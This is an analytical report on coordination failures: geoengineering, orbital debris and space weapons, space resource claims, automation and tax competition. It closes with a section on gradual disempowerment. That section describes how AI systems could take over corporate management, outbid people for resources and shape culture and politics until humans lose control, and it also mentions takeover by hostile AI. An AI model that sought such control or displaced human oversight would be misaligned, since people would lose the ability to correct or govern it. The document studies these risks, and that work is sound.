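Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The leading proposal is to spray particles into the stratosphere from aircraft, and researchers have estimated that an early programme might cost only a few billion dollars a year. Many states could afford that alone. Because the spraying would affect everyone, one state could do too much, which is the reverse of the usual problem of states doing too little.

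Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. Suppose cooling costs almost nothing, and three states want 0, 0.5 and 1.5°C of it. The third state sprays until the planet cools by 1.5°C, and the other two cannot opt out. They may blame the programme for any drought or flood that follows, whether or not it was the cause. A state that objected could threaten the aircraft or try to warm the planet again, and the dispute could escalate to war.

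The remedy would be an agreement on restraint, or on who decides how much cooling there should be. Satellites could detect a large programme, so compliance would be easier to verify than in many arms control problems. But restraint would be harder to secure, because a government whose people were dying in heatwaves might see it as abandoning them.

Kemp thinks the greatest danger comes from stopping geoengineering suddenly. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, but the CO2 stays, so warming that would have taken decades would arrive within years. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could ground the aircraft and add rapid warming to the original disaster. Geoengineering might therefore make the typical outcome milder but the worst outcome more severe.

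Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this danger is easy to exaggerate. States would have some months to resume spraying before most of the warming returned, and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready. Their argument is convincing if a technical fault or an attack on one base stops the spraying, but weaker if the countries that hold the spare aircraft go to war with each other.

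## Space: crowded orbits, weapons and claims beyond Earth

Coordination could fail in space over debris, weapons or claims to resources. Debris could make some orbits useless without killing many people. Attacks on satellites could help start a nuclear war. Claims beyond Earth could have the largest and most lasting effects, but only if people or machines settle space on a large scale.

### How a debris cascade works

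Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, less than 2,000 km up, where objects typically collide at about 10 km a second. At that speed, a fragment a few millimetres wide can end a mission. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, proposed that beyond a certain density of objects, one collision would lead to another until debris grew out of control. Santa Clara University's *On the pressing issue of space debris* quotes their comparison of this process to the formation of the asteroid belt, which took much longer.

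Collisions increase faster than the number of objects, because every new object can hit all the others. Ten times as many satellites means a hundred times as many collisions, as the astronomer Jonathan McDowell told Inverse. Suppose that N objects have aN² collisions a year, that each collision adds F fragments, and that drag from the thin upper air removes a share μ of the objects each year. Debris then grows without any new launches when aFN² is greater than μN, which means when

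N > μ / (aF)

For example, assume that 10,000 objects have one collision every ten years, each collision adds 1,000 fragments, and drag removes 2% of objects a year. Collisions add 100 fragments a year and drag removes 200 objects, so the orbit slowly clears. With 40,000 objects, collisions add 1,600 fragments a year and drag removes only 800. The two rates are equal at 20,000 objects. This calculation treats all objects as alike, although a small fragment causes far less new debris than a dead satellite does.

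The threshold is lower at higher altitudes, where there is less air to slow debris. According to Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, debris below 300 km falls within days or weeks, but debris above 600 km stays up for many years. A collision can also affect distant orbits. *Space Sustainability* (2026) describes how a working Iridium satellite hit a dead Russian one 790 km up in 2009, spreading debris to altitudes from 200 to 1,700 km.

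The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) expects the amount of debris in low orbit to keep growing even if nobody launches anything again, because objects already there will collide. If current trends continue, it thinks a cascade of collisions could develop over the next few centuries. So far, though, most fragments have come from explosions and other break-ups rather than collisions.

### How crowded the orbits are

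On 2 November 2026 ESA counted about 15,800 working satellites and 47,360 tracked objects. McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026) listed 17,316 active satellites on 26 November, including 11,177 in SpaceX's Starlink network. Launches between those dates cannot explain the whole gap, so ESA and McDowell probably classify satellites differently. ESA also estimates that there are 1.5 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 cm across and 230 million between 1 mm and 1 cm, nearly all too small to track.

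Satellite operators avoid collisions by steering. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to November 2025, an average of one every 1.8 minutes. The CRASH Clock in *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected time, if all steering stopped, until two tracked objects came close enough for a collision to be possible.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of such an approach within 24 hours |
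|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | less than 1% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The percentages follow from the formula 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is one day and τ is the clock's value. The clock counts any two satellites that pass within 10 metres of each other as a possible collision, because many satellites have long solar panels that could be pointing in any direction. With a limit of about 5 metres, the clock's value for June 2025 is 23 days.

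Operators could lose control of their satellites in a severe solar storm. In May 2024 a storm thickened the upper atmosphere, and nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit had to manoeuvre within three days, which made their positions hard to predict. The storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense. The clock measures how soon an accident might follow a loss of control, not how close a cascade is. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, after which shipping continued.

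### Why operators add too much risk, and what a fee would do

A satellite operator bears only part of the collision risk it adds, so it has little reason to launch fewer satellites, and a competitor could take its customers if it did. In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) modelled what would happen if operators paid an annual fee for each satellite equal to the harm it does to others.

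The best fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises by roughly 14% a year to about $235,000 in 2040. For comparison, the average satellite made a profit of $2.1 million in 2015. A $235,000 fee would stop a company from launching a satellite that earned it $100,000 a year but cost other operators $235,000. The fee would raise the long-run value of the industry from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion, because companies would lose fewer satellites and launch fewer of little value.

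Removing debris helps much less in the model. Even if someone removed half of all debris every year for free, the industry would recover at most 9.5% of the value it loses by having no fee, and in some versions of the model removal slightly increases the loss. Companies that tolerate a 0.1% annual chance of losing a satellite respond to a cleaner orbit by launching more, until the risk is 0.1% again.

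The dollar figures are rough. Rao and colleagues used data that ended in 2017, before the very large constellations, and assumed that a cascade could not happen, so they probably underestimated the fee's value. One company now owns almost two-thirds of active satellites, so it bears much of the risk it creates. A monopoly would bear all of that risk and would not need a fee, but it would also have great power over everyone who depends on satellites. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares the dominant space companies with the East India Companies, which took on the functions of states where governments had little reach.

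Each country could collect the fee from its own companies and keep the money if they all charged the same rate. Getting every country to do so is the hard part, because one with a lower fee would attract operators, while debris from their satellites would threaten everyone's satellites.

### A million data centres

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a constellation of up to one million satellites that would serve as AI data centres. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and the rest by 2040, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026). The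 constellation may end up far smaller than the approved maximum. Eight other companies have similar plans.

In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) calculated how many satellites each of 16 constellations could maintain before its own break-ups caused debris to grow without limit. He assumed an otherwise empty orbit and good avoidance of collisions. Starmind exceeds its limit, as does China's Guowang, which has 12,992 planned satellites. Four others exceed theirs under different but plausible assumptions about their satellites, and another three would cause debris to grow until it levelled off.

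The result depends on more than the number of satellites. A planned Starlink service with 15,000 satellites stays below both limits, while a Eutelsat constellation of 528, which would fly higher, exceeds the milder one. "Without limit" describes how the debris would grow over an unlimited time, so the calculation cannot show that a cascade would happen this century.

Lewis argues that regulators approve such plans because they assess the risk from a single satellite and treat its chance of hitting a large object as zero as long as it can steer. A national regulator has the same incentive problem as a company. The United States would get most of the profit and AI computing from Starmind, but every country's satellites would face the debris.

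### What a cascade would and would not destroy

The popular image of a cascade is a shell of debris that traps humanity on Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, estimates how likely this is. Satellites spend years among the debris, but a rocket on its way to deep space passes through in about 500 seconds. If one lethal fragment crosses each square metre every 10¹¹ seconds, a rocket with an area of 100 square metres can expect

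10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions

or one for every two million launches. In a severe cascade that made the debris 500,000 times worse, it could expect 0.25 collisions. The chance of getting through would be e^(−0.25), or 78%, so successful launches would cost about 28% more. Shielding would reduce the extra cost.

The note estimates that unprotected launches would become impossible at around a million tonnes of debris, assuming the worst mix of sizes and altitudes. Everything now in orbit weighs about 17,500 tonnes. But SpaceX has said that a Starmind satellite will weigh 3,000 kg, so a million of them would weigh 3 million tonnes. A third of that mass would have to shatter into millimetre-sized pieces to reach the limit, which is very unlikely. Still, how reassuring the estimate is depends on how much mass people put into orbit.

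A cascade of collisions would mainly damage satellites in low orbit, which provide internet access, images of the Earth, weather data and much of the evidence that governments use to check compliance with arms control agreements. Navigation satellites, about 20,000 km up, and the television and weather satellites at 36,000 km would survive. The losses would be expensive, and some could last for generations. But people lived without satellites until 1957, and losing them could not plausibly lead to extinction except through war.

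### Weapons in space

The United States, China, Russia and India have all shown that they can destroy a satellite with a missile, according to a Stanford study reported by Space Insider. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 2,650 catalogued pieces of debris still in orbit from anti-satellite weapons, compared with 760 from accidental collisions. Many of the 2,650 pieces come from a single Chinese test in 2007.

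A ban on destructive anti-satellite tests is among the easier agreements to verify because good radar can detect the debris. The United States promised in 2022 not to carry out such tests, and 155 states backed the idea in the UN General Assembly that December, while Russia and China voted against it. The promise does not cover owning the weapons, jamming signals or approaching another country's satellite. Missile-defense interceptors can also usually hit satellites.

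Military satellites create a dangerous incentive to strike first because they are valuable and hard to protect. The situation resembles a stag hunt, in that both sides do best if neither attacks, but a side that expects an attack on its satellites at the start of a war does better to attack first. Commanders have already described space and cyber forces as among the first to move in one campaign, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

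In February 2024 US officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, then two months later vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would destroy nearby satellites immediately and damage many others over the following months as radiation built up in their electronics. It would harm every country's satellites, including Russia's, but Russia has fewer to lose than the United States, so mutual dependence on satellites deters it less.

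### Missile defence and blinded satellites

Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme, is meant to include interceptors in orbit. Congress has appropriated about $37 billion for related missile defence over two years, according to AlixPartners, a consulting firm. Even a defensive shield can make a rival fear losing its ability to retaliate.

Suppose a state has 300 nuclear warheads and its rival can intercept 80% of those it launches. If the state launches them all, 60 get through, still a national disaster for the rival. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90% of the warheads, the state has 30 left, and only six get through. The defence therefore protects the rival much better if the rival attacks first. A state that fears a first strike can build more missiles, prepare to launch them sooner or plan to destroy the interceptors, and each response makes the other side less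 safe.

Warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes. If they go dark, a government has to guess whether the cause was a fault, a solar storm, debris or an attack. Its guess will depend on how tense things already are. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that a nuclear attack is imminent, that an attacker would blind its satellites first 80% of the time, and that they would otherwise fail 1% of the time. Once they fail, the chance of an attack is

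(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 45%

In peacetime, the same failure would raise a starting estimate of one in 100,000 to less than 0.1%. James Acton, who studies nuclear policy, pointed out in 2018 that some warning satellites also help in conventional wars. An attacker might hit them to protect its conventional missiles, and its opponent might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

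Forethought worries that a debris cascade could have a similar effect, since losing missile detection and arms control monitoring could make a first strike more attractive. The concern is reasonable for new networks in low orbit, but many existing American warning satellites orbit much higher, where a cascade would not reach them. Ground radars also provide some warning, and a state with missiles on submarines can wait for better information because it could retaliate even after an attack. Space weapons are therefore best seen as a risk factor for nuclear war, and it is unclear how likely such a war would be to cause extinction.

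### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic law of space, and every major space power has joined it. It bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and from building military bases or testing weapons on the Moon. No state may claim territory beyond Earth, whether by declaring sovereignty or occupying it. States must also authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space.

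The Outer Space Treaty has large gaps. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that attack satellites from the ground. It provides for no inspections in orbit and no penalties, and a state can leave with a year's notice. It also doesn't settle whether a company owns the ice it digs up on the Moon. The United States passed a law in 2015 giving its companies ownership of what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares these resources the common heritage of mankind, but no country that launches its own astronauts has joined it.

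The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States drew up in 2020, treat resource extraction as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty. They also provide for "safety zones", areas around a site where others should consult the operator before they come close. More than 55 countries had signed by the end of 2025. China and Russia have not signed. They lead a separate programme, the International Lunar Research Station, with about a dozen partners, including Thailand, which has also signed the Accords.

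The two groups would both benefit from rules that keep landing craft from showering each other's equipment with dust. But both are interested in the Moon's south pole, where a few sunlit ridges lie close to craters that probably hold ice. A safety zone around the best ridge could work like a territorial claim, even though the treaty forbids such claims. Each group would accept a common rule but would prefer its own, and whoever arrives first will have more bargaining power.

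UN talks in 2026 have produced no binding rules on space resources or space weapons. A working group of the UN's space committee is due to finish drafting principles on space resources in 2027, but the committee decides by consensus and the principles would be voluntary. Separate talks on preventing an arms race in space run until 2028. China and Russia want a treaty against placing weapons in space, while the United States and its allies have preferred rules about behaviour, partly because it is hard to define a space weapon or check that nobody has one. *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) considered a new agreement between states unlikely, but pointed out that the 1967 treaty was a product of the Cold War.

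### Lasting claims and conflicts

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make humanity less safe. Settlements on different worlds would grow apart in politics and culture, and eventually perhaps in biology. They would have no common government, and almost any spacecraft with enough energy to travel between planets could be used as a weapon. Anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Deudney would limit space activity to what helps people on Earth and give up on colonies, at least for a long time.

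The usual reply, that a self-sufficient settlement would protect humanity against a disaster on Earth, is true of some disasters, such as a natural pandemic. A settlement would help less against a hostile AI or a war, which could spread to it, and any settlement would need supplies from Earth for decades. Deudney's case is also uncertain, because distance makes attacks slow and easy to see coming.

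In a 2022 profile of space governance for 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, Fin Moorhouse argued that most of humanity's future could lie beyond Earth, that hardly anyone works on how to govern space, and that states can agree on rules more easily before they know who will gain from them. Moorhouse also accepted that early rules might not last and that it is hard to know now which ones would help.

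Moorhouse later joined Forethought, where he and William MacAskill argued in 2025 that AI could make these questions pressing much sooner. If AI and robots can build more robots, industry could expand into space very quickly. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever captured even a small part of the rest would have far more than everybody else combined. A head start alone may be enough to secure a lasting lead. If two powers' industries in space both double every year and one begins two years earlier, the earlier one will always be four times as large and hold 80% of the total. If larger industries also grow faster, its share will keep rising.

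It is less clear whether the leader could exclude everyone else. Forethought considers whether a state could set up a self-sufficient base beyond Earth, then fill low orbit with fine debris to stop others from following. It thinks this would be difficult, because shielded rockets could probably still get through and nobody could launch thousands of tonnes of debris quickly or in secret. The need for such a large, visible launch effort also makes an agreement against it relatively easy to monitor.

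Deudney fears that space settlements will stay in danger because attack is easy. The Forethought researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse are more concerned that defence will be easy, especially between stars, so that whoever takes a star system first can keep it for ever. Arms control would be the priority if Deudney is right, and a fair division of resources if MacAskill and Moorhouse are, but nobody yet knows which.

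### Can it wait?

Nobody has built a settlement that could survive without Earth, and a government facing a climate or AI crisis has more urgent things to do. The strongest reason to wait may come from people who take the long-run argument seriously. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, thinks the first power to start surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would probably gain a decisive advantage. The commenter thinks this may be only 10 to 35 years away, unless AI settles the contest first.

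A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a leader in AI will become dominant before it needs resources from space, because the economy on Earth could still grow so much. The essay's author replied that space might still favour whoever got there first. If the commenter is right, preventing a takeover on Earth matters much more than dividing up the asteroids, and a comparison of risks could easily count the same takeover twice, once under AI and once under space, as it could with the economic transition.

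The argument for waiting is weaker for rules that require states to give up little. States signed the Outer Space Treaty two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, agreeing not to claim territory there when none of them held any. The same agreement would be much harder to reach if a mining company were already working on the best ridge.

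## Economic transition: automation, tax competition and loss of human influence

The economic transition leaves states less time to agree on rules than space does, because companies are already replacing workers with AI. Competition between firms could push automation further than even the firms' owners would like, and competition between states could leave governments unable to tax the profits. Later governments could repair both kinds of damage, but people might never regain influence over firms and states that no longer needed their work.

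### Firms that automate too much

A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker has less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models several identical firms that sell to the same customers. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. AI does a task more cheaply than a worker, but each additional task is harder to automate. Laid-off workers recover part of their income from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the firms' products, while the owners spend nothing on them. The model assumes that every firm knows all of this.

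Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the spending that the firms lose as a result, and k a measure of how quickly tasks get harder to automate. With N firms, the one that automates bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending, so its best level of automation is

(s − ℓ/N) / k

The level that would bring the most profit to all the firms together is lower:

(s − ℓ) / k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms. They set the wage for each task at 1, the cost of AI per task at 0.3, and k at 1. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of their income on the firms' products. Then s is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and ℓ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35.

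| | Best for the firms together | Result of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 65% |
| Gain in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Fall in workers' income | 24.5% | 45.5% |

Each firm earns most by automating 65% of its tasks, whatever its rivals do. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back would therefore not change how much any firm automates. If four of the seven firms chose their automation levels jointly, they would automate 50% of their tasks, and the other three would stay at 65%.

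The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that task causes other firms. Here the tax is 0.3, and it lowers automation to 35%. A tax on profits doesn't affect automation, because the choice that brings the most profit before tax also brings the most after it. A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would help people who lose their jobs, but it adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate, so it doesn't change firms' decisions. Retraining and profit-sharing remove only part of the excess automation. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little.

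Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that a model of one sector understates the danger, since layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. Whether it does depends on where the money saved on wages goes. If owners spent half of their income on the firms' products, automation would fall only from 65% to 61%, but the gap would close as they approached spending all of it. Across a whole economy, owners mostly invest the profits they don't spend on themselves, for example in data centres, and that investment is also revenue for firms. The model also leaves out a central bank, which could cut interest rates when demand fell. It is therefore more convincing for a single industry than for the whole economy.

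The dilemma between firms would also disappear in the extreme case where AI cost nothing and was easy enough to install (a k of 0.65 or less in the example), because automating every task would then be best for the firms as a group too. Workers would lose 70% of their income and owners would have no reason to agree on restraint, so the coordination failure would be replaced by a conflict between owners and workers.

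A country that taxed automation when others did not could drive it abroad, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out, and might need a border charge like the EU's on carbon. This risk matters more for call centres and software than for work that has to happen near the customer, such as nursing or building.

### Why productivity gains have not become shorter hours

Dasdan uses similar reasoning to explain why technology has not brought the 15-hour week, or about 780 hours a year, that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, but workers typically put in between 1,350 and 2,200 hours a year.

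In Dasdan's model, a firm whose workers become more productive can either cut their hours or keep the hours and sell more. Suppose two equal firms share a market worth 100, each pays 20 for labour, and productivity doubles. If both halve their hours, each earns 50 − 10 = 40. If only one keeps its hours, it takes two-thirds of the market and earns about 47, while its rival earns about 23. If both keep their hours, each earns 50 − 20 = 30. In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns more by keeping its hours whatever its rival does, so both keep them.

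But the model contradicts itself by assuming that workers keep their full pay when hours fall and that firms' wage bills fall by half. If pay stays the same, each firm earns 30 whether both cut hours or both expand, so only the workers gain from shorter hours. The model also fixes the size of the market, which makes the extra output worthless, although people have become far richer since 1930.

History fits the corrected version better. Annual hours in industrial economies fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, mostly before the 1970s. Firms competed throughout that period, so competition alone cannot explain why the fall stopped. Dasdan credits the earlier reductions mainly to unions and legislation, as one would expect if workers gained from them and firms did not. He thinks competitive pressure has since weakened these protections. Weaker unions, or a preference for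 higher pay over more leisure, would explain the stall equally well. Germans still work about 450 fewer hours a year than Americans while competing in the same world markets, so a single country has considerable freedom to choose shorter hours.

### Taxing profits that can move

Most rich countries raise much of their tax revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI could erode this source just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and taxed at 30%, while profits are 40% and taxed at 15%. A national income of 100 then yields 24 in tax. If wages fall to 20% of income, revenue drops to 18. Growth might offset this loss, since revenue would be 36 if national income also doubled. Otherwise, the government could restore revenue to 24 by taxing profits at 22.5%, but companies can move profits abroad more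 easily than workers can move themselves.

Suppose companies earn 100 in total in two countries, A and B. They report 50 in each if tax rates are equal, but move 30 to the country with the lower rate if the rates differ. The table shows each country's tax revenue, with A's first.

| | B taxes at 30% | B taxes at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A taxes at 30% | 15, 15 | 6, 16 |
| A taxes at 20% | 16, 6 | 10, 10 |

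Each country raises more at 20% whatever the other does, so each ends up with 10 instead of 15. Each then has a reason to cut again, because a country that lowered its rate from 20% to 15% would raise 12.

The global minimum tax was originally meant to set agreed limits on corporate tax competition, according to the OECD (2025), the organisation of mostly rich countries that hosts the negotiations. The minimum rate is 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a company reports a profit of €30 million in a tax haven that charges 5%. The haven collects €1.5 million, and the company's home country can collect the missing €3 million. If the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can. Since the company will pay €4.5 million either way, the haven has reason to charge 15% and keep all of it. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar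 2?*, cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial windfalls. Speck also asks whether states will now compete through tax incentives instead.

The United States has won an exemption that, from 2026, stops other countries from topping up the tax American multinationals pay in low-tax countries, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) explains that the 147 members of the negotiating group accepted this on the grounds that US law already taxes those companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly. RSM, an accounting network, adds that no other country qualified at the start.

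American companies still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its own borders, according to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package*. They would stop owing it in any haven that dropped the tax. The haven would lose revenue from European companies, whose home countries would collect the difference, but it could attract American ones. The US taxes foreign profits itself, but a company can average its tax rates across countries, so 25% in one place can offset 5% in another. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the exemption covers many of the companies whose profits would grow most if AI replaced labour. Even so, Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief for a group that campaigns against tax havens, prefer the deal to abandoning the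 minimum tax.

Governments also have taxes that companies cannot avoid by moving profits, such as consumption taxes, which depend on where the customer lives. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect consumption taxes to become a main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. They would distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive investment, since taxing investment slows growth.

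Autonomous AI systems might later absorb so many resources that taxes on human consumption would no longer raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because a heavy tax brings in revenue now but leaves less to grow and be taxed later. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value the future. A government could use this advice only if it still controlled the systems and still wanted to help its citizens.

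### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Markets, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them. Voting and consumer choice give people direct control. The need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers also gives them influence, even in countries where votes count for little. AI that did people's work better and more cheaply would remove that need.

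People without wages would have little say over what companies produce. A firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that let AI decide, so competition would push people out of management as well. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of control shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their needs. Suppose people control 90% of an economy and AI systems control the rest. The human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 20%. After 20 years, people are 80% richer but control only 30% of the economy. Their disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run companies then outbid them for the land and energy they need.

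In culture, AI would produce more of the news, stories and arguments people encounter, and would become a companion to many people. Until now, a belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves has tended to die out with them. Such beliefs would be less likely to die out once machines did the work, and ideas that favoured handing more control to AI could spread even if they harmed the people who held them.

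The argument about the state rests on an analogy with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to those citizens. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and policed its territory with machines would have little to fear from a strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny. Losses of human influence in one area could also lead to losses in others. For example, rich AI-run companies could lobby for laws that suited them, while AI-written media persuaded voters that those laws were fair.

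Rentier states are mixed evidence on whether people keep political influence when their government does not depend on their taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. The Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously but give them few political rights. Strong institutions can therefore outlast that dependence, and people can lose influence without becoming poor. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who have votes but mostly no longer work. But Norway and the Gulf states still need people to run their hospitals and armies, so none of these cases shows what a state would do if it needed no workers or soldiers.

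In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that people would still own the capital after wages disappeared. All the income would go to them unless AI systems gained property of their own, and governments could tax those systems if they did. He expects extreme inequality between people, but not a loss of control by everyone. The reply is that property is secure only while the state is willing to protect it. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but in an automated economy she would have nothing to fall back on. Davidson's argument also offers little reassurance to most people, because they own little capital.

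Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let themselves lose power, because they are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and well-aligned AI could warn them. One reply is that leaders can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no say in what it collects. But this example is weak support for a quiet loss of control, because British monarchs lost most of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone.

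Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But permanent rule by a few dozen people would also be an existential catastrophe, so his objection is mainly about who would end up in control. If the danger depends on misaligned AI, it belongs with the risks from frontier AI.

His best argument is that a slow loss of influence would give people years to notice it and respond, with AI to help them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. Mass unemployment could instead lead voters to restrict AI, or shrink the markets that fund it. A slow process is easier to stop, but people might still fail to act, as the mackerel states did when they kept overfishing despite years of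 clear warnings. Voters who waited too long might also lose the power to impose restrictions.

### Evidence from the labour market

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that some companies have already made deep staff cuts. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

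Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025 and cited AI as a primary cause in more than half of the cases. These attributions are unreliable because a company may prefer to blame AI when the real cause is falling sales. Data centre expansion is also creating skilled jobs, some of which can pay more than the jobs AI replaces.

Layoff counts miss people whom employers never hired. Research cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found early signs that AI is affecting entry-level workers disproportionately. This effect is hard to separate from other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which gave companies a reason to hire less.

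Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effects their model predicts in industries such as customer support, where the software company Salesforce has replaced 4,000 agents with AI. Workers displaced in earlier waves of layoffs suffered large and persistent losses of earnings, which fits the model's assumption that displaced workers recover only part of their income. The clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling as firms laid people off, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March that displacement had not yet reached the scale needed to show this.

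These figures are weak evidence about the extreme case. Employers still need most people's work, so nobody can yet observe how governments would treat citizens whose work had no value. Today's demand for workers also doesn't rule out the extreme case, because AI is improving quickly and companies take time to reorganise around it. The share of national income that goes to wages, and the share of tax revenue that comes from them, would be better guides to whether people were losing economic leverage.

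### What people could reverse

| Outcome | Could people recover? | Does prevention need an international agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours despite rising productivity | Yes | No |
| Mass unemployment with too little support | Yes | No, although tax competition makes support harder to fund |
| Loss of tax revenue from mobile profits | Yes | In part |
| A worldwide depression that leads to war | Probably | In part |
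| Permanent rule by the few people who control AI | No | In part, since one country's laws cannot restrain a group based in another |
| Permanent loss of influence by everyone | No | Probably, since states that kept people in charge could fall behind |

Mass unemployment with too little support would mainly be a national policy failure. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sees a "decent possibility" of lasting job losses. He suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers that keep their staff and, if the losses prove permanent, a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. A government could introduce any of these measures without waiting for other governments.

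A depression could become a global catastrophe if it led to war. Mass unemployment in Germany in the early 1930s helped bring the Nazis to power, and the war that followed killed tens of millions of people. The world recovered, so economic collapse is better classed as a risk factor than as an existential catastrophe.

The two existential outcomes require much more than the loss of jobs. Machines would have to replace police and soldiers as well as office workers, because a ruler who needs people to enforce orders can still face a mutiny. The people or AI systems in control would also have to keep every rival out of power permanently. Mass unemployment would probably come well before that point, while people could still vote. If a government gave its citizens lasting part-ownership of AI during that earlier period, they would keep some influence after losing their wages, provided that the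 courts still enforced their claims.

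## Estimating how likely and how severe each catastrophe is

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed describing any risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and an existential catastrophe is global and terminal. Bostrom later extended scope to include future generations.

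On this scale, a debris cascade or severe warming would be global but probably endurable for humanity, while a permanent loss of human influence could be terminal even if nobody died.

### A likely disaster or an unlikely extinction

Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing a billion people, after which the world recovers, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The first has 100 million expected deaths and the second 8 million. The first is therefore 12.5 times as bad if we count only people alive at the time.

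Extinction also prevents every later life. Let F be the number of people who would otherwise have lived in the future, and w the weight each of them gets relative to a person alive today. The extinction risk is worse when

0.001 × (8 billion + wF) > 0.1 × 1 billion

which means when wF is more than 92 billion. About 130 million babies are born each year, so 92 billion is roughly 700 years of births. Someone who gives future people full weight and expects humanity to last longer than that will rank the extinction risk first. If each future person counts for only 1%, humanity would have to last 70,000 years. Forecasters can try to estimate F, but w is a value judgement, so better forecasting alone cannot settle the ranking.

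### The main estimates

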